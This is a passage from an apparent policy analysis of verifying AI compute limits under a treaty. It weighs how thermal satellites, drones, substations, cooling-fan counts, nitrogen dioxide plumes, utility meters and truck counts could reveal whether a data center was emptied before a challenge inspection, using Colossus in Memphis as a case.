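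The cooling may also differ. Many mines blow outside air past the machines, while newer AI data centers often use liquid cooling. But if a mine and an AI data center used the same power and the same cooling equipment, analysts could not tell them apart in a thermal image. This would be a problem for a treaty that limited AI computing but not bitcoin mining.

### Where the electricity goes

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat. Computers don't lift or push anything, and the signals that leave through fiber-optic cables carry very little energy. A site that steadily draws 100 megawatts must therefore get rid of about 100 megawatts of heat.

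Most of this heat leaves in moving air or evaporated water. Researchers at Arizona State University studied four data centers near Phoenix, from a 36-megawatt building to a 169-megawatt campus. Air-cooled condensers at such sites blow out air 14 to 25 °F (8 to 14 °C) warmer than the surrounding air, according to ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). If the exhaust is 10 °C warmer, removing 100 megawatts of heat takes about 8,000 cubic meters of air per second.

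Evaporating about 40 liters of water a second can remove the same amount of heat. The outside of a cooling tower may then be only slightly warmer than the air around it.

A thermal satellite mainly records the surfaces that this heat has warmed, such as fan grilles, pipes and metal casings. It can't detect most of the heat itself because its camera uses wavelengths that pass easily through air, warm or cold, so that it can image the ground.

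### How little of the heat the camera records

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a warmer surface gives off more. The extra power that a warm surface radiates, compared with one at the temperature of its surroundings, is:

extra power = *ε* × *σ* × *A* × (*T*₁⁴ − *T*₀⁴)

Here *A* is the area of the surface, *T*₁ is its temperature and *T*₀ is the temperature of its surroundings. Both temperatures are in kelvins, which are the same size as degrees Celsius but start at absolute zero, so 300 kelvins is about 27 °C. The emissivity, *ε*, is the heat the surface radiates as a fraction of what a perfect radiator would emit at the same temperature, and is about 0.9 for most painted surfaces. The constant *σ* is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.

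Suppose a 100-megawatt data center has 10,000 square meters of cooling surface, 15 kelvins warmer than its 300-kelvin surroundings:

1. 315⁴ − 300⁴ is about 1.75 billion.
2. Multiplying by *σ* and by 0.9 gives about 89 watts per square meter.
3. Over 10,000 square meters, this comes to about 0.9 megawatts.

This is less than 1 percent of the site's 100 megawatts. The rest leaves mainly in air or water vapor.

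The share of a site's heat that leaves as radiation depends on the cooling system, so analysts can't work out the total from radiation alone. If the same site used evaporation and kept its surfaces only 3 kelvins above their surroundings, they would radiate about 0.17 megawatts extra. The site would look about a fifth as bright while using the same power. Faster fans can also make a site look fainter, because they remove the same heat with cooler air. Bare metal looks colder than it is because it has low emissivity.

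Sunlight causes a bigger error. In full sun, 10,000 square meters of roof receive about 10 megawatts, roughly 11 times the extra radiation in the example. An empty warehouse with a dark roof can look hotter at noon than a busy data center with a white one. Night pictures avoid most of this error, although concrete can stay warm for hours after sunset.

Water can hide the heat even better. Teague and colleagues estimated that a current of about 0.17 meters per second would keep the sea above a 200-megawatt underwater data center from warming by more than 0.3 °C, which is within natural variation. In a calm lake, a 150-megawatt data center could warm the surface by about 0.7 °C, or up to 2.4 °C in summer, when the warm upper layer mixes less with the water below. They think hiding a data center underwater would be harder than disguising it as an ordinary industrial building.

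Infrared brightness is therefore much better at showing which units are running than how much power a site uses. If 15 of 20 identical chillers are warm in a night image and the other five are as cold as the roof, those five are probably off. Analysts can estimate a site's capacity better by counting the cooling units and looking up their ratings.

### HotSat-2, Landsat and drones

SatVu launched HotSat-2 on March 30, 2026, and began selling its pictures on June 29. The satellite can take still images and videos of up to 60 seconds, by day or night, according to SatNews (2026). Landsat 8 and 9 are US government satellites whose pictures are free. The table compares these satellites with a small drone carrying a thermal camera.

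| | HotSat-2 | Landsat 8 and 9 | Thermal drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground covered by one pixel | 3.5 m wide | 100 m wide | Usually well under 1 m wide |
| Infrared waveband | Mid-wave, about 3.7 to 5 micrometers | Long-wave, about 10.6 to 12.5 micrometers | Usually long-wave, about 8 to 14 micrometers |
| Chances to take a picture | Up to about two a day | One every eight days from the pair, in most places | Many a day, if a crew is nearby |
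| Weather | Thick cloud blocks the view | Thick cloud blocks the view | Can fly below cloud, but not in heavy rain or strong wind |

A Landsat pixel covers 10,000 square meters, about the area of 800 HotSat-2 pixels. If chillers 15 °C warmer than the roof fill a twentieth of that pixel, they raise its average temperature by only about 0.75 °C. Landsat may show that a large building is warm, but not which chillers are running.

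A poster from HAQAST, a NASA program that helps people use satellite data, includes a Landsat 8 image of a data center in Atlanta that is visibly warmer than its surroundings. The image, which draws on data from January to June 2022, doesn't show how much of the warmth came from the servers and how much from sunlight on the roof.

Landsat's long intervals between passes are another problem. Each satellite returns to a place every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a paper on simulating heat in cities. With two satellites evenly spaced, the chance of a pass during a 48-hour waiting period is about one in four, before allowing for cloud. *Daily Land Surface Temperature Reconstruction in Landsat Cross-Track Areas* (2025) estimates temperatures for the missing days using machine learning and daily weather data. But estimates based on the weather can't show that someone switched off a data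 center on a day without an image.

Warm equipment stands out well in HotSat-2's mid-wave band because brightness there rises steeply with temperature. At a wavelength of 4 micrometers, a surface at 315 kelvins is about 77 percent brighter than one at 300 kelvins, but at 11 micrometers it is only about 23 percent brighter. But mid-wave pictures taken in daylight also contain some reflected sunlight.

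HotSat-2 is less suited to measuring exact temperatures. Teague and colleagues explain that satellites measuring sea temperature compare two long-wave channels, near 11 and 12 micrometers, to correct for water vapor in the air. HotSat-2 lacks these channels. This matters little when comparing two chillers in the same picture, but more when comparing pictures from a dry night and a humid one.

A single satellite in low orbit can't watch a site around the clock, even under a clear sky, because it spends most of the day over other places. SatVu therefore goes too far in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) when it promises investors round-the-clock oversight "regardless of weather".

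SatVu plans to launch more satellites, which would shorten the gaps between pictures, but clouds would still block some views. As of June 2026, it intended to launch HotSat-3 later in the year. In March, SatVu (2026) described a future constellation of eight satellites, but it has since spoken of ten or more. Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* (2026) reports that ten satellites would allow up to 20 pictures of a site per day and that SatVu expects to complete the constellation by the end of 2029. This implies that each satellite would have up to two chances per day to photograph a site, the basis for the HotSat-2 figure in the table. In a 48-hour waiting period, one satellite would have at most about four chances, and all ten would have up to 40.

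Drones give the clearest pictures. For PBS's *We Saw What AI Data Centers Don't Want You to See*, a reporter flew one from a neighbor's land beside the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas. The drone's thermal camera showed that one of the site's ten gas turbines was running that day. The reporter had counted at least a dozen turbines with strong heat signatures at a power plant for xAI's data center in Southaven, Mississippi.

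The picture of the large plume at Stargate is better evidence that the turbine was on than of how hard it was running. Someone in the film takes the plume to mean that the operators were running the turbine "full tilt", but a turbine at half power also has very hot exhaust.

The flights also depended on neighbors who let the reporter use their land. A foreign drone crew would be unlikely to get such access near a secret site in an unfriendly country. Inspectors might get it if the treaty allowed, but they would not arrive until after the waiting period.

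### The dispute over heat islands

*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, 2026) reported in March that data centers warm the ground for kilometers around. If so, even coarse satellites could help to find the ones that are running. The team used ground temperatures from a NASA satellite dataset for 2004 to 2024, on a 500-meter grid. Of more than 11,000 data centers, it kept the 8,472 outside dense urban areas, to reduce the effect of other activity on the temperature.

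The researchers removed seasonal changes and compared each site's temperature when it opened with its average over earlier months. They found an average rise of about 2 °C, with individual sites ranging from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. The average rise was still 1 °C 4.5 kilometers away, and they detected some warming up to 10 kilometers away. They estimated the warming could affect more than 340 million people.

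Comparing a place with its past can't separate the heat from the servers from the effects of the new building, its parking lots and anything else built nearby. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, argues that concrete roofs and parking lots alone could account for the warming. He also points out that most of the sites were small, around 10 to 20 megawatts, and that operators power them up gradually. Judge works for the Uptime Institute, which advises the data center industry, but his point about size is easy to check.

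Ground at 15 °C that warms by 1 °C radiates about 5.4 watts more per square meter. Over a circle with a radius of 4.5 kilometers, or about 64 square kilometers, that would add up to roughly 340 megawatts, at least 17 times the heat a 10-to-20-megawatt data center gives off. This estimate does not include heat exchange with the air, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

A study published in *Environmental Research Letters* in November 2026 reached a similar conclusion. Jiawei Jing of the Makuhari Development Corporation and colleagues examined 13 years of thermal satellite images of 12 data centers near Tokyo, built between 2011 and 2025. Unlike Marinoni and colleagues, they also looked at control sites for comparison. Harper (2026), in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*, summarizes their results:

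- By day, the ground became 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler after a data center opened, because its roof reflected more sunlight than the fields it had replaced.
- At night, the change directly over the buildings was negligible, and clusters of data centers warmed the ground by less than 0.3 °C.
- In dry and continental climates, the nights became warmer during construction, before anyone had plugged in a server.
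- Warming on the scale that Marinoni and colleagues reported would take 6 to 43 times more heat than the data centers can release.

The Tokyo study is the more convincing of the two because it uses control sites and reports day and night results separately. But 12 data centers in one area are a small sample, and roofs and parking lots don't fully explain the earlier result. If construction caused the warming, it should have appeared during the building work rather than jumping in the month the data center opened.

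The Arizona State researchers did find warming nearby, but they measured the temperature of the air instead of the ground. They drove cars with temperature sensors around the four Phoenix sites between June and October 2025. Air downwind was 1.3 to 1.6 °F (0.7 to 0.9 °C) warmer on average than air upwind, and up to 4 °F (2.2 °C) warmer at times. They detected the difference up to a third of a mile away. This broadly agrees with the Tokyo study, which allows for slight warming of the air within a few hundred meters of the vents in dry climates.

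Zhan, Bechtel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* that satellite readings of ground temperature are a poor guide to the air temperature people feel in cities generally.

The Tokyo results mean that treaty analysts can't rely on warm ground to find a data center. Daytime pictures are also harder to interpret, since a new data center running at full power may look cooler than the field it replaced. Analysts need pictures sharp enough to show the cooling equipment itself, preferably taken at night.

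### A shutdown during the waiting period

Workers normally switch servers off before removing them. If the inspected state emptied a hall during the waiting period, the cooling units that served it would probably go cold. An analyst might see a row of 20 warm chillers the night before the demand and only 15 the next night.

Different equipment cools at different speeds. As a rough rule, the temperature difference between an object and the air shrinks by the same fraction in each equal period of time:

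difference after time *t* = starting difference × e^(−*t*/*τ*)

The time constant, *τ*, is the time the temperature difference takes to fall to about 37 percent of its starting value. It might be around ten minutes for the thin metal coils of a chiller with its fans still running. For a large transformer, which contains many tons of oil and steel, it is typically a few hours. The table uses three hours for the transformer and starts with both objects 15 °C warmer than the air.

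| Time since the shutdown | Chiller coils | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.7 °C warmer than the air | 12.7 °C warmer |
| 3 hours | No measurable difference | 5.5 °C warmer |
| 6 hours | No measurable difference | 2.0 °C warmer |
| 12 hours | No measurable difference | 0.3 °C warmer |

Cold chillers next to a warm transformer could therefore mean that someone switched off the hall within the past few hours. This evidence is weaker in practice, because a transformer connected to the grid gives off some heat even when nothing is using its power, and it may also serve other halls that are still running.

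After half a day, analysts could tell little from the picture about when the shutdown happened. As with the truck at Taji, they would know only that something had changed between two pictures, which might be a day apart.

Weather can cause a false alarm. If a cold front passes between two pictures, everything at the site will look cooler in the second. Analysts can account for this by comparing the chillers with something nearby whose heat output should not have changed, such as an unheated warehouse or the cooling units of another hall.

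One public example of a partial shutdown is an oil refinery in India, where HotSat-2 detected a drop in energy generation, according to Payload. A refinery's furnaces and boilers are far hotter than a data center's chillers, so a change there should be easier to see.

Removing a few servers would be much harder to detect. If workers took out a tenth of a hall's servers and the fans kept running at the same speed, a cooling unit that had been 15 °C warmer than the air would be about 13.5 °C warmer. An ordinary change in the wind could cause the same drop. If the control system slowed the fans to match the smaller load, the unit's temperature might not change at all.

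### Why a cold hall is ambiguous

A thermal picture of a cold hall can't show whether the chips are still inside. Chips that are switched off give off no heat, so a hall full of them looks the same as an empty one. Idle chips still draw some power and would make the hall slightly warmer. But the cooling units might run only now and then, and a satellite could easily pass between cycles and miss the heat.

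Operators also shut down halls for ordinary reasons, such as to repair cooling pipes, replace old servers or use less electricity when the grid is short of power. An honest government might even order a shutdown because inspectors were coming, to protect its customers' data or to keep the chips from doing anything the inspectors could question.

A warm hall also does not prove that the chips are still there. Engineers test the power and cooling systems of new data centers with load banks, large electric heaters that stand in for the servers. A government could use the same heaters to keep the chillers warm while workers removed the chips. It would need enough heaters on site before the demand, but their delivery would attract little attention because they are ordinary equipment. Load banks also weaken SatVu's claim that heat shows when a data center has gone into operation, because the first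 warm picture might show a test.

A good baseline would make a cold hall more informative. If the hall's chillers were warm in 29 of 30 clear night pictures from the past three months, but cold on the first night after the inspected state learned the location, inspectors would have a reason to go to that hall first. They could look for empty racks and ask for the repair orders and electricity records from that night.

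## Memphis, Tennessee: turbines, substations and cooling as signs of power use

A government that has emptied a data center is unlikely to volunteer its electricity records. But much of the equipment that powers and cools a data center stands outdoors and can be photographed from above. Colossus, a complex that Elon Musk's AI company xAI began in Memphis in 2024 to train its chatbot Grok, is unusually well documented. Lawyers, journalists, a utility and two teams of satellite researchers have published evidence about its power supply.

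The first site, Colossus 1, is in southwest Memphis. Colossus 2 is near the Mississippi state line and gets its power from xAI's own gas plant about 1.5 kilometers away in Southaven, Mississippi.

### Thirty-five turbines and a permit for 15

The local utility could not supply enough power for Colossus 1 in time, so xAI brought in gas turbines. In January 2025, the company applied for a county permit to run 15. That spring, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit that opposed the turbines, arranged for a small plane to photograph the site, and the pictures showed 35 turbines.

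The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said that only 15 turbines were running. The first flight's photographs could not have settled the matter, because a turbine looks much the same in an ordinary photograph whether it is on or off. A second flight on April 24 carried a thermal camera, and its pictures showed more than 30 running, according to SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The software developer Simon Willison, citing the Guardian, puts the number at 33.

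County officials argued that temporary turbines did not need a permit. After SELC threatened to sue in June 2025, xAI removed the turbines that its application did not cover, and on July 2 the county approved the other 15. SELC appealed, but in December the local air pollution board dismissed the case as moot without ruling on whether the 35 turbines had been legal.

The same dispute moved to Southaven. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeated that even portable turbines need permits, but Mississippi's regulator said this did not change its exemption for turbines on trailers. The civil rights group NAACP sued xAI in April. On October 30, a federal judge rejected the exemption and refused to dismiss the case (Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

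The change in the number of turbines at Colossus 1 may be the most useful part of the story for a treaty. A satellite picture from October 19, 2025, shows 12 turbines there, which was within the permit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. An analyst who used turbines to measure power use would have concluded that the site had cut its power use by two thirds since the spring, but it had been switching to the grid. A new substation had begun to supply the site on May 1, bringing its grid power to 150 megawatts, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025).

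### The substations

A substation lowers the voltage of electricity from transmission lines. In the United States, it usually looks from above like a gray concrete lot with metal frames and large boxes, which are the transformers. Colossus 1 has three.

In July 2024, the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published a satellite picture marking an existing 8-megawatt substation and the site of a future 150-megawatt one. A third substation appears only in later pictures. Because it is about as large as the 150-megawatt one, the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. This matches the utility's statement in May 2025 that xAI had asked for another 150 megawatts and that a substation was under construction to provide them.

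This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the analyst could compare the site with a labeled substation of the same size next door, from the same utility. At a secret site abroad, an analyst might have nothing to compare with, and in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates the transformers may be indoors.

The utility also said the new 150-megawatt substation was delivering 142 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists treats the difference as a sign that estimates from pictures are only roughly accurate. A simpler explanation is that xAI was entitled to 150 megawatts in total and the old substation supplied the other 8. In that case, one could infer little from the 142 megawatts about how much the new substation could carry.

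### Counting fans to estimate megawatts

Cooling equipment offers a more general way to estimate power use, because nearly every large AI data center needs it, whatever its source of power. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains that the chips are packed too tightly for air blown out of the sides of the building to remove enough heat. Epoch AI tracks the growth of AI, and in November 2025 it launched a public database of large data centers, whose power it estimates partly by counting fans.

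Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the calculation:

1. **Identify the type of unit.** An air-cooled chiller is a long box with many small fans, which blow air over coils of refrigerant. A cooling tower has a few much larger fans and cools water by letting some of it evaporate.
2. **Count and measure.** Analysts count the units and the fans on each, and measure the fans' diameter and the area each unit covers. Counting small fans takes pictures with pixels of 30 centimeters or less.
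3. **Estimate the cooling capacity of one unit.** Epoch AI fitted formulas to the specifications of hundreds of products, with separate ones for chillers and towers.
4. **Work out the IT power.** This is the electricity for the computing equipment alone. Analysts multiply the capacity of one unit by the number of units, then divide by a "cooling overhead", because the units also remove heat from lights and power supplies.
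5. **Work out the power of the whole site.** Analysts multiply the IT power by the ratio of the site's total power capacity to its IT capacity. Epoch AI normally assumes 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

Suppose a cloud company's site has 55 chillers that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat, and the cooling overhead is 1.1. Together the chillers can remove 110 megawatts, so the IT power is 110 ÷ 1.1 = 100 megawatts, and the whole site can draw about 120 megawatts.

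At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which by the usual industry conversion comes to about 212 megawatts. The two figures are close, but their agreement checks only the first three steps. Two sites with identical towers could have different amounts of computing equipment if one had more spare cooling.

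Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, the true value would therefore be between 71 and 140 megawatts about four times in five. The real error could be larger, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using some of the same sites on which it measured the error. Under a treaty with a 100-megawatt limit, fan counts could identify a 300-megawatt site as a violation, but they could not settle a dispute over a 110-megawatt site.

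Colossus 1 has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI's power estimates for it range from about 200 to 500 megawatts, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That range includes the 300 megawatts xAI had requested from the utility, but it is too wide to confirm that figure.

The worst mistakes come from the first step. When Epoch AI looked at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The analysts caught the error because that was far too much for a building of that size, but they might have missed a similar mistake that turned 60 megawatts into 120.

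A government that wanted to hide a data center could also choose a design with fewer fans visible from above. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of its AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space, but a government hiding a site might accept some inefficiency.

Other evidence can narrow the range. For the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's power, some based on cooling equipment or chips and others on direct reports of power capacity. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

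### Capacity and actual draw

All these counts measure capacity, the most power a site could use. Capacity changes over months, as crews pour concrete and install equipment, but the power a site draws can change in minutes. If workers switched off and removed half the servers on the first night of a waiting period, the next morning's picture would show the same 55 chillers, and a satellite camera cannot measure how fast their fans are turning.

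Turbine capacity can be much larger than actual output even when nobody is hiding anything. By May 2026, the Southaven plant's turbines had a total capacity of about 1.5 gigawatts. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the plant's pollution from April to July using the operator's record of running hours. Its figures imply an average output of about 590 megawatts, well under half of the May capacity.

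Before a state demands an inspection, estimates of capacity still help it decide which site to name. While it waits for the inspectors to arrive, only signs of actual power use can help.

| Sign | Who must cooperate | How soon the data could arrive | Could a different power source mask a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot turbine exhaust | Nobody for a satellite, neighbors for a drone | Hours after a clear view | Yes, grid power or batteries can replace the turbines |
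| Nitrogen dioxide from turbines | Nobody | About two weeks | Yes, in the same way |
| Gas deliveries | The pipeline company | About a day | Yes, in the same way |
| Cooling-tower plumes | Nobody | Hours after a clear view | No |
| Utility meter | The utility, and in practice its government | Minutes with a live feed | Yes, turbines for as long as they have gas, batteries for hours |
| Load swings on the grid | The grid operator, or someone with a sensor nearby | Seconds to minutes with a live feed | Yes, batteries can smooth them and turbines can keep them off the grid |

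### Turbine exhaust

A running turbine's exhaust is much hotter than a chiller, so it is easier to spot in a thermal image. *'A different set of rules'* reports that the news organization Floodlight flew a thermal drone at Southaven in late January 2026 and found 27 turbines, 15 of them running. Public records showed that xAI had used at least 18 of the turbines since November, so some that were off during the flight had run at other times.

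According to the NAACP's complaint, at least 27 turbines had a combined capacity of 495 megawatts or more. If those were the same 27, and the 15 that were running were of average size, those 15 could have produced up to about 275 megawatts. They may have produced much less because, as at Rockdale, infrared brightness is a poor measure of how hard a machine is running.

The turbines are also at a distance from the computers, so a perimeter drawn around Colossus 2 would leave out the plant that powers it, much as the fence line at Tarmiya in Iraq would have left out the distant substation. Analysts have to find the power source before the waiting period begins. Even then, cold turbines may only mean that the data center has switched to grid power, as much of Colossus 1 did in 2025.

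### Nitrogen dioxide from orbit

Burning gas at high temperatures makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides. One of these, nitrogen dioxide, absorbs particular wavelengths of sunlight, so satellites can measure how much of it is in the air below them. The American instrument TEMPO takes these measurements hourly during daylight over the contiguous United States, while the European instrument TROPOMI covers the whole world about once a day.

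Qiang and colleagues measured the difference between the air within 5 kilometers of the Southaven turbines and the air 10 to 20 kilometers away, then compared it with the difference at the same hours and dates in 2024 and 2025. From April to July 2026, the difference grew by an amount equal to about 49 percent of the earlier average near the site. None of 655 other American urban locations had as unusual a change in the TROPOMI data. The same method detected no increase at a large data center campus still under construction in Louisiana, which suggests that building work alone doesn't cause one.

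This is strong evidence for finding a large gas-powered site, and collecting it requires no help from anyone on the ground. But Qiang and colleagues found that their method could not have detected the change until May 2026, about nine months after the first turbines arrived in August 2025.

Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) got results faster in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*. They rotated the TEMPO pictures to a common wind direction so that faint plumes lined up, then averaged two weeks at a time. They first detected the plant in December 2025. A single pass is much less reliable, with a random error that can exceed 50 percent. If xAI had halved the plant's output overnight, one picture the next day could easily have failed to show it.

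The two teams also disagree about the amount. Gauld and colleagues estimate that the plant released an average of 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour after February 2026, give or take 165. Qiang and colleagues estimate about 216 kilograms an hour from April to July, based on running hours and the emission rates of each turbine model.

Differences in output can't explain the whole gap between the estimates. The turbines without the best pollution controls had an average capacity of about 930 megawatts in the period Gauld and colleagues studied. If they had run at full power the whole time, at the 0.46 kilograms per megawatt-hour that Qiang and colleagues assume, they would have released about 430 kilograms an hour, half of the satellite estimate. Either the turbines are dirtier than their test results suggest or the satellite method overstates the total. Gauld and colleagues multiplied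 their raw result of 489 kilograms an hour by 1.78 because their method had underestimated emissions at seven power plants with monitors in the chimneys. Even the raw result is more than twice Qiang and colleagues' estimate.

Until someone resolves this, an analyst who estimates a site's power use from its nitrogen dioxide could be wrong by a factor of four.

The inspected state could also legally hide most of the signal by fitting turbines with selective catalytic reduction, a common pollution control that uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. As of late July 2026, only 14 of Southaven's 69 turbines had it. Qiang and colleagues estimate that their method could detect emissions of about 100 kilograms an hour at this site in spring conditions. At the emission rates they use, turbines without the control would reach that level when generating about 220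 megawatts, and turbines with it at about 2,500 megawatts. Gauld and colleagues agree that their method could not detect a plant that met the limits in xAI's permit for 41 permanent turbines, about 47 kilograms an hour.

Weather and surroundings also affect whether a satellite can detect a plume. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Global variability in the detectability of power plant NO2 plumes from space*, used TROPOMI pictures of more than 6,000 power plants to train a model that predicts when a plume will be detectable. A requesting state could use such a model to judge whether a missing plume is evidence that a plant is off. If a running plant had only a 20 percent chance of being detected that day, a picture without a plume would be almost no evidence that it was off.

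### Gas deliveries and running hours

Records can show a plant's output more directly than its pollution does. Qiang and colleagues checked their estimate against the scheduled gas deliveries that the pipeline company posted online. With emission rates from tests of similar turbines, the deliveries from mid-July to September implied 181 to 309 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, a range that includes their figure. This supports their view of how much gas the turbines burned, but it can't settle the argument over emissions because the amount released per unit of gas is taken from those tests.

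The contracts were also informative, because the pipeline capacity reserved for the site rose on May 7, 2026, the month the plant reached 1.5 gigawatts.

Analysts can use a plant's scheduled gas deliveries to estimate roughly how much it expects to burn that day, soon enough to be useful during a 48-hour wait. Running hours took longer to report, and xAI's consultants did not send the June figures to the state until July 10. Both kinds of record depend on American rules, and a government facing a challenge inspection could stop publishing them. Stopping would be suspicious if it had published them every day for a year, which is a reason for the treaty to require routine publication.

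### Cooling-tower plumes

A big advantage of watching cooling tower plumes is that a site can't mask its heat by changing its power source. The heat has to leave whether the electricity comes from the grid, a turbine or a battery.

The size of a cooling tower's visible plume depends as much on the weather as on the heat from the computers. Water vapor is invisible, and a white cloud appears only where the warm, damp air from the tower cools enough for droplets to form. A tower removing 50 megawatts of heat evaporates about half as much water as one removing 100, but both could produce a large white plume on a cold, damp morning and might produce no visible plume on a hot, dry afternoon.

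A plume in a picture is therefore good evidence that a cooling tower was running, but a missing plume is weak evidence that the tower was off. The best check would be to compare it with another cooling tower nearby. If the data center's tower and a power station's tower 5 kilometers away had both shown plumes on similar mornings all month, but at 7 a.m. one day only the power station's did, a shutdown would be a reasonable guess. At a site like Colossus 1, however, operators with both kinds of equipment might be able to shift some of the load from towers to air-cooled chillers, which make no plume.

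This reasoning rests on physics instead of measurements at data centers. Before a treaty relied on it, someone would need to photograph a few cooling towers over a year and compare the pictures with the sites' electricity records.

### Meters and batteries

The utility's meter is the best single source for grid power. It works at night and under cloud, and a live feed could show a drop within minutes. But in Memphis the utility has published only how much power xAI was receiving and how much it had requested, not its hourly use, so even an American analyst could not have used those figures to detect a shutdown on a particular night.

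In another country, the utility would answer to the government under suspicion. A treaty could require a sealed meter that sends readings to the inspectors, but only at sites the government had declared, so an undeclared site would have no such meter when the demand for an inspection arrived.

A grid meter also misses power that a site generates itself. Colossus 2 had nearly a gigawatt of computing equipment in July 2026 and a private gas plant to run it. If a site had both a grid connection and its own turbines, its operators could start the turbines as they cut their use of the grid, and the meter would show a shutdown that had not happened. They could do the reverse to hide a real shutdown. Inspectors would need a meter on every source of power, or on the cables into the computer halls.

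Batteries could mask a change for a shorter time. In May 2025, Colossus 1 had batteries that could deliver 150 megawatts during power cuts or when the grid was short of power. If they could sustain that for four hours, they would hold 600 megawatt-hours. Operators who switched off 100 megawatts of servers while the batteries were empty could then charge the batteries at 100 megawatts and keep the meter reading steady for six hours. After that, they would need something else to use the power, such as load banks.

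Six hours of the 48-hour wait could be enough to load the trucks before anyone saw the meter reading fall.

A drop in power use can also have an innocent cause. xAI takes part in a program in which customers use less grid power when demand is high. According to Epoch AI's guide, some data centers agree to cut their use sharply for 1 to 5 percent of the time in return for more power than the grid could otherwise offer. The grid operator would know whether it had asked for a cut at the time, so this explanation is easier to check than most.

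### Load swings from AI training

An AI training run could leave a recognizable pattern in a site's power use, because its chips all work on one job and tend to stop together. A run interrupted as often as Meta's would stop about 15 times in 48 hours. If each stop cut a 100-megawatt site's draw to 40 megawatts for a few minutes, a sensor on its power line would record a series of sudden drops and recoveries. Power use at a data center answering questions from the public would more likely rise and fall gradually with the time of day.

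This is attractive because none of the other signs can distinguish training from other kinds of computing. It could also help to date a shutdown, since removing the chips would cause a lasting drop.

The measurement is hard to get. A change of 60 megawatts is obvious on the line that feeds the site but tiny on a regional grid that carries tens of thousands of megawatts. The grid operator can measure that line, but an outsider would have to use a nearby sensor and separate the data center's swings from those of factories and other large customers. Finding out how often that works would take trials at known sites.

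Operators also have ordinary reasons to remove the pattern. Sudden swings in power use are hard on generators and other equipment, and batteries can absorb them. A steady power draw could therefore mean that the site was not training a model, or that it was and batteries were absorbing the swings.

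## Trucks leaving a 100-megawatt data center: what satellites would catch in 48 hours

Batteries and spare turbines can disguise a data center's power use, but a government that wanted inspectors to find empty halls would have to remove the servers, most likely by truck. The chance of photographing those trucks depends on how many there are, how long they stay, and how often a satellite gets a clear picture.

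Suppose a state demands an inspection of an undeclared data center with 100 megawatts of IT power, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable applies with the minimum notice. The inspected state must start recording vehicle exits by hour 24 and bring the inspectors to the perimeter by hour 48, but trucks may leave in the meantime.

### Racks and truckloads

AI servers stand in tall metal racks. HPE, which sells Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack, rates it at 132 kilowatts. The rack holds 72 AI chips, is 2.5 meters tall, and weighs 3,300 pounds (1.5 metric tons) with its coolant. Network switches, storage and other computers also use some of the IT power, and Epoch AI allows an extra 14 percent for them. The estimate then takes four steps:

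1. Each rack, with its share of the other equipment, uses 132 × 1.14 = about 150 kilowatts.
2. 100 megawatts is therefore enough for about 660 racks, which hold about 48,000 chips.
3. The racks weigh about 990 tons.
4. If a large truck carries 20 tons, removing them takes about 50 loads.

The 20-ton payload is an assumption. Trucks would reach their weight limit long before they ran out of floor space, because the 13 racks in a load would cover only about 8 square meters.

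A GB300 rack weighs nearly 4,000 pounds in its shipping crate, according to Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin rack weighs about that much without a crate, but it draws 190 to 230 kilowatts, so the same amount of power can run fewer of them (Hashrate Index).

| Equipment | Racks in 100 megawatts | Weight of each | Loads of 20 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, uncrated | 660 | 1.5 tons | 50 |
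| GB300, crated | 660 | 1.8 tons | 60 |
| Vera Rubin, uncrated | 380 to 460 | 1.8 tons | 35 to 42 |

The data center would hold about as many of the older GB200 racks as GB300 racks. Supermicro's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* lists the rack's operating power as 125 to 135 kilowatts, which works out at 650 to 700 racks.

Companies also change the design. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta data center with 83,000 GB200 chips, or about 770 sets of 72 chips per 100 megawatts. That is more than in the estimate above, partly because Meta planned to run the chips at about 80 percent of maximum power to fit more in. Meta also splits each set between two racks and adds four racks of cooling equipment for each set, because the buildings have no liquid cooling of their own. So 100 megawatts of the site would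 have about 4,600 of these racks, but only the 1,540 with chips would be worth hiding.

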